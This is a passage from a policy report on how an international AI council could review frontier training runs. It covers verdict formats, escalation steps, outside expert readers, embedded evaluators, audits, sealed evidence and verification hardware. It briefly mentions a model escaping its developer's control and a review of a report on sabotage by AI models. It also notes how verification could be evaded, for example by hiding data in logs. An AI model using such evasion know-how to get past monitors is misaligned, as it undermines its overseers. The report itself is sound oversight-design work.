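| Full report | How large the run was, where it took place, how good the model is and which method to try | Whether to approve the model, and whether the condition is the right one |
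| Summary with ranges | That a large new model is good at hacking and not yet ready for customers | Whether a second test sounds sensible, but not whether the safeguards will hold |
| Verdict with the rule | That a new model found at least 21 flaws | Whether to accept the verdict or send it back |
| Annual count | Almost nothing about Run A until the model goes on sale | Next year's rules and budget, but nothing about Run A |

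The verdict reveals more than its author might expect, because anyone can look up Rule 4. The test has 41 possible results, from 0 to 40, and the rule narrows them to 20. If a reader thought all the results equally likely, the mention of Rule 4 would give them about one bit of information, compared with 5.4 bits for the exact score. The secretariat could avoid disclosing even that much by requiring the second test for every model and reporting only that the developer had met all the rules so far.

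With the annual count, someone other than the council has to decide. That could be acceptable for ordinary approvals if the council had agreed on the rules beforehand. For a refusal, governors would probably want at least the summary, because they might have to defend the decision to an angry home state.

For approvals, reporting only the verdict seems the best starting point. The council can then accept or question the decision without the paper revealing the method, the site or the exact score. But the council can't send a verdict back for a good reason unless it has some way to tell that something is wrong.

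### Fixed dates, standard conditions and a right to comment

The council could hide the length of each review by announcing every decision on a fixed date, such as the 60th day after the application. Rivals would then learn nothing from a decision that arrived on time. But if the secretariat finished all the easy cases and only half the hard ones by day 60, every case still open would be hard, and a rival that had put the chance of a hard case at 31% on day 31 would now be certain of it.

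A later date would include more of the hard cases but make the other developers wait longer. Where open models trail the leading closed ones by only four to eight months, each extra month of waiting uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a developer's lead. Many developers might rather let rivals guess about their reviews than wait.

Standard conditions work better because they reveal less about individual developers. If every developer has to pass a second cyber test before release, reporting that requirement reveals nothing about Run A's first score. The Seabed Authority's exploration contracts similarly contain the same standard clauses for every contractor. One of these clauses let the Secretary-General question all 21 contractors at once.

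A second test that takes a few days is a light enough burden to require of ten developers, even if only one of them needs it, but a six-month ban on sales is too heavy. The secretariat could make the lighter conditions standard and send the unusual ones only to the developer and its home state, while the council's notice stated that special conditions applied. Rivals would still know that something was unusual, but not whether it concerned hacking, biology or the developer's security.

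Letting the developer comment on a notice before it goes to the council would catch mistakes and careless disclosures. Run A's developer might point out that "a second cyber test in August" reveals its launch plans and ask to change the wording to "a second cyber test before release". The change would not remove anything the governors need for the vote.

The NORI case shows that such a right needs clear terms on both sides. NORI had until 31 May to answer three questions, but instead asked what rules the inquiry followed and what evidence it relied on. The Authority later offered to talk and extended the deadline to 5 July, by which time the dispute was in court. NORI may have been stalling, or may not have known what it was accused of.

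An AI body could give the developer the draft notice and the evidence behind it, with perhaps ten days to reply. The developer could correct facts and identify trade secrets, but the secretariat would decide what to change. OpenAI had more control over the public report on the Hugging Face attack, since it could remove text itself. The secretariat should keep the earlier draft in case someone later asks what the developer wanted to remove.

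### More detail after a suspicion

The secretariat could give the council short verdicts in ordinary cases and more detail only when it suspects a violation, so most developers' methods and scores would never appear in a council paper. The IAEA's reports on Iran followed roughly this pattern, although no written rule required it.

One objection is that governors will read a sudden increase in detail as an accusation. If they have received one-line verdicts on Run A's developer for three years and then get a 20-page report, they will assume before reading it that the developer has done something wrong. The Seabed Authority's experience supports this. Its Council wrote that it had made no finding against the two contractors, but the press had taken its earlier wording as a warning to TMC, and both contractors went to court.

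The secretariat could send longer reports on some reviews chosen at random. Suppose it completes 20 reviews a year and one of them raises a suspicion. If only that case gets a long report, everyone will know that the report signals a suspicion. If the secretariat also picks one in four of the other 19 at random, it will send about five more long reports on average. The chance that any given long report concerns a suspicion then falls from 100% to about 17%.

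But issuing long reports at random would make about five blameless developers a year disclose more than usual to protect one suspect. The secretariat could reduce the damage by using the summary with ranges as the long version, though governors would soon notice if reports on real suspicions were longer than the rest. Random reports could disguise the start of an inquiry, but not an inquiry that lasted a long time.

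The Seabed Authority's treatment of its nine contractors suggests a better way. Extra detail went first to the contractor and its sponsoring state, while the Council learned only that the Commission had concerns about some companies. Eight of the nine cleared themselves without appearing by name in a Council paper. An AI secretariat could do the same and inform the council in steps:

1. When a concern arises, the developer and its home state get the evidence, and the council gets nothing beyond the usual count of open questions.
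2. If the reply is late or incomplete, the developer gets a warning and a final date.
3. If the concern remains after that date, the council gets the developer's name, the rule in question, the relevant evidence and the developer's reply.

The Seabed Authority takes a year to complete these steps, which would be far too slow for a model that might reach customers in two months. An AI body might have to complete them in three weeks, and go directly to the council if a model had escaped its developer's control. It would also need a way to deal with a home state that withheld evidence to protect its company.

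By the last step, the detail is an accusation, whatever the format. But the developer would at least have seen the evidence first, and governors would have its answer in the same file. They would also know which rule was at issue, so they wouldn't have to guess how serious the matter was from the report's length.

Developers would also want the council to know when they were no longer under suspicion. In July 2026, the International Seabed Authority reported that three of the four contractors it had named a year earlier had made changes to address its concerns. It added that it would keep monitoring them, so the report did not fully clear even those three.

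## How a council could check a verdict without seeing the evidence

A council that receives only the sentence "Run A has met the rules" has to trust the secretariat, but can't tell from that sentence whether it should. Suppose one run in twenty breaks a rule and the secretariat never wrongly accuses a developer. If it catches 80% of violations, about 1% of the runs it clears will have broken a rule. If it catches only 20%, about 4% will have. The council would receive the same notice for a cleared run in either case. The better secretariat would refuse more runs, but with 20 reviews a year, the difference would be about four refusals in five years instead of one, so governors would need a long time to notice it.

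The MIRI draft would address this distrust by showing the United States and China everything. A body that wants to keep a developer's secrets from that developer's rivals needs other ways to check its own staff.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the standard example of a clean record that misled other governments. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The secretariat reported no sign of trouble in its annual conclusions. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

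Iraq's agreement also covered undeclared material, but routine inspections checked only declared material, at agreed points in declared facilities. The Agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it thought Iraq's information was inadequate, but it had never used this power to look for an undeclared site in any country. The inspectors' routine work did not include checking whether Iraq had a secret programme, and they were largely right that the declared material was still in peaceful use.

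A plain statement of what the inspectors had not looked for would have been more useful to governors than the inspectors' files, and it would have disclosed no secrets. The files would not have helped much because they were about the declared sites. A verdict on Run A could include a similar statement that it covers one declared run at one data centre, and that nobody has checked whether the developer has another.

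### The dispute over the state-level concept

During the 1990s, the IAEA's Board confirmed that the secretariat should also look for undeclared material, which requires more judgement than counting what a state has declared. The secretariat began to consider each state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, an approach it has called the state-level concept since 2004. It also wrote tailored inspection plans for some states. Member states wanted to know how it was judging them. Russia, the most prominent critic, objected particularly to the secretariat's use of intelligence from other governments.

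In September 2012, the General Conference, where every member has a seat, asked the secretariat to explain the concept to the Board. Director General Yukiya Amano submitted a report in August 2013, but some governments still had questions. The secretariat held six technical meetings with them. A year after the first report, Amano sent the Board a second one of about 60 pages, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

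The 2014 report explains the method. It lists the objectives for each type of safeguards agreement and six factors that can differ between states, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its own accounting for nuclear material, and its cooperation with inspectors. It also describes how the secretariat evaluates information and reaches conclusions. At the time, 53 states had individual plans, but these remained in internal documents. Any member could therefore learn that cooperation was a factor, but not how the secretariat judged a particular state's cooperation, such as Japan's.

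An AI body could publish its method while withholding the facts of each case. The method would include the kinds of test it uses, the thresholds, how reviewers should weigh conflicting results, and who can overrule the reviewers. Governors could argue about these rules before any particular run came up, when they didn't yet know which country's developer a strict rule would hurt. The secretariat would have to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to answer them.

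A published method shows how reviewers are supposed to judge a case, but someone has to read the files to check whether the secretariat followed it. The IAEA promised "uniform processes" that would treat states consistently, and a government that distrusted the staff could not confirm from the report that it had done so. Russia kept criticising the concept after 2014.

### Experts who read the file for the council

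The council could appoint a few experts to read the whole file on Run A at a secure site and report only on whether the evidence supports the verdict. METR has already done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by AI models, METR read the unredacted text and a draft internal review by an Anthropic team. It tried to mark every place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see.

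Such a reader can also disagree. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in another Anthropic risk report, again with non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. An expert could similarly criticise a secretariat's reasoning without disclosing how the model worked or how much compute it took.

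Agreeing on the experts would be harder. A rival state's nominee could remember a training method as easily as an inspector could. Experts from countries with no leading developer would be safer, but many of the people qualified to judge the file have probably worked for one of the companies. The council could bar experts from joining a developer for a year or two after reading a file. By then, most of what they knew would be out of date. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors include cooling-off periods.

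### What embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying a closer version of this arrangement with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

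By early October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

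The terms that have since become public vary a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for Anthropic. Transluce describes its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research, another OpenAI assessor.

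| Evaluator | What it may publish | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Its findings, without approval | Require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves | Withhold approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
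| Transluce, at OpenAI | A report on released models | Request redactions of non-public information; the agreement bars all results on internal-only models |

Anthropic therefore can't veto METR's conclusions but can stop SecureBio from publishing. OpenAI can't suppress a finding by Apollo merely because it is embarrassing, but it can keep Transluce's results on an unreleased model from the public. An international body would care most about unreleased models. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

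Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A council would need a similar arrangement, with a short public version and a full one for a small group that can act on it. However, the committee's members oversee OpenAI and have no rival developer to help, as a council's member states might.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a fault that an attacker could use, provided the company can't extend it indefinitely.

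Critics have worried more about access than redaction. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

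The critics' point also holds for the council's experts. An expert who reads only what the developer selected may honestly confirm a verdict that the missing documents would contradict. The experts should at least be able to ask for more documents and tell the council when the developer refuses. Transluce has the right to ask OpenAI for more, and plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

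### A verdict with most of the evidence removed

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers mostly had to take METR's conclusion on trust.

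METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that an explanation of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for not publishing information about compute and training.

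McCandlish said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators, but it shows what a council might receive from its experts. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone else might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, so a council should probably appoint at least two experts for each file and let them disagree in writing.

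### An auditor for the secretariat

Experts who read a file before the vote can judge one run. An independent auditor could check the secretariat's work over a whole year by reopening a random sample of reviews. Suppose the secretariat completed 20 reviews and handled 3 of them badly. If the auditor reopened 5, the chance of finding at least one bad review would be

1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 60%.

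If 3 of 20 reviews were bad, an auditor who reopened 10 at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one were bad, a random sample of 5 would find it a quarter of the time, so this kind of audit is better at catching careless habits than a single corrupt decision. The auditor could also reopen every refusal and withdrawn application, since there would be few of them.

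An audit after the vote would reveal less valuable information than an expert's reading before it, because most of the files would be months old. But it would come too late to stop a dangerous model. The council would also have to appoint the auditor itself, because a Director General could choose a friendly one. The IAEA's external auditor examines its accounts and management but doesn't redo its safeguards conclusions. An auditor who could reopen reviews of training runs is still only an idea.

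### Sealing the evidence

If someone will examine a file later, the council needs to know that nobody has changed it in the meantime. A cryptographic hash function can show this. It turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

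For Run A, the council could use a hash as follows:

1. On the day of the verdict, the secretariat and the developer agree on the contents of the file and each compute its hash.
2. The council receives the verdict and the hash, and the file stays in a vault in the home state.
3. On a date set in advance, or earlier if enough governors vote for it, an expert opens the file and computes the hash again. If the two match, this is the file the secretariat sealed.

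A hash of a very short file can reveal the contents. If the file held only Run A's score, a rival could hash all 41 possible scores in a moment and see which hash matched. The secretariat can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeping that number in the vault as well.

It could also seal each line of the report separately, with a different random number for each. Governors could then open the capability results after nine months, when they would be mostly harmless, and leave the line on methods sealed.

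A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the secretariat sealed it, but a file with a false test score or missing results would pass the same check. The home state might also refuse to open the vault, leaving governors with no file to compare with the hash. To guard against this, the secretariat could keep an encrypted copy abroad and split the key among five governments so that any three could open it together. But any three could also open it early, and the developer would want a say in which five governments held the key.

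The software for all of this exists and is mostly free. Governments would still have to agree on who may order an opening, and that will likely take much longer than the technical work.

### Machines that report only whether a rule was met

With experts, auditors and sealed files, some people still know the developer's secrets. A machine could reduce their number by checking the evidence and reporting only the answer. Some of the methods Baker and colleagues describe could do this. The developer would declare the code, data and chips it used for Run A. A small "trusted cluster", a group of computers that rival states could jointly secure, would then repeat parts of the training to check the declaration. Power meters would help show whether the declaration left out any computing.

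The size of the machine's output limits how much it can reveal about a developer's methods. "Rule met" or "rule not met" is one bit, which can't describe an algorithm. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, enough for 1,000 characters of plain text, and a training method can be explained in less than that. If the machine also sent out a small log file, someone who had tampered with the machine could hide the method there.

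A council that can choose its questions can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers. Suppose governors know that Run A used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and can ask the machine whether it used more than any figure they choose. If they halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time, five answers would narrow it from a factor of ten to about 7%. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance.

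Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The first three are technical, and the other three depend on people.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they compute for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
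| Power meters and other sensors | Secured computers repeat some of the work and check the total | Technical problems remain, and trusted clusters still have to be built |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use, but their effect is uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Used elsewhere, but people may lie successfully |
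| National intelligence | States collect their own evidence | Used elsewhere, but hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that developers or states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially, so for now a council would have to rely mainly on people.

Better machines could confirm that a model scored below a threshold, but not that the threshold was the right one, and they couldn't settle questions such as whether safeguards are "adequate". Machines at a declared data centre also wouldn't help find an undeclared one, which was the problem in Iraq. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are more likely to find a secret site.

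### Would a rival's government accept the verdict?

A government on the council wouldn't have to let a competitor's most powerful model go ahead solely because an international official had reported that it met the rules. It could also question the experts, read the auditor's report, vote to open a sealed file, and compare the verdict with its own intelligence.

These checks are more useful if they don't all depend on the same evidence. If three checks each independently catch half of all false verdicts, only one false verdict in eight gets past all of them. If all three rely on a file that the developer has falsified, they may all miss the same false verdict. A suspicious government should therefore want at least one check that uses evidence the developer doesn't control, such as power meter readings or a whistleblower's account.

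A member state also has a selfish reason to accept short verdicts. If it won the right to read the file on Run A, other states would have the same right to read the files on its own developers' next runs. This argument is much weaker for a state with no leading developer, which has nothing to lose by demanding the file. Such a state is also less able to use what it learns, although it could pass the information on.

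Some governments would still refuse to accept the verdict. A government that believes the secretariat favours its rival will distrust the experts and the auditor too. It may also vote against any training run that could give the rival a military advantage, whatever the evidence shows. It couldn't stop an approval alone under majority voting, but with a veto it could block a rival's run until it had seen the whole file.
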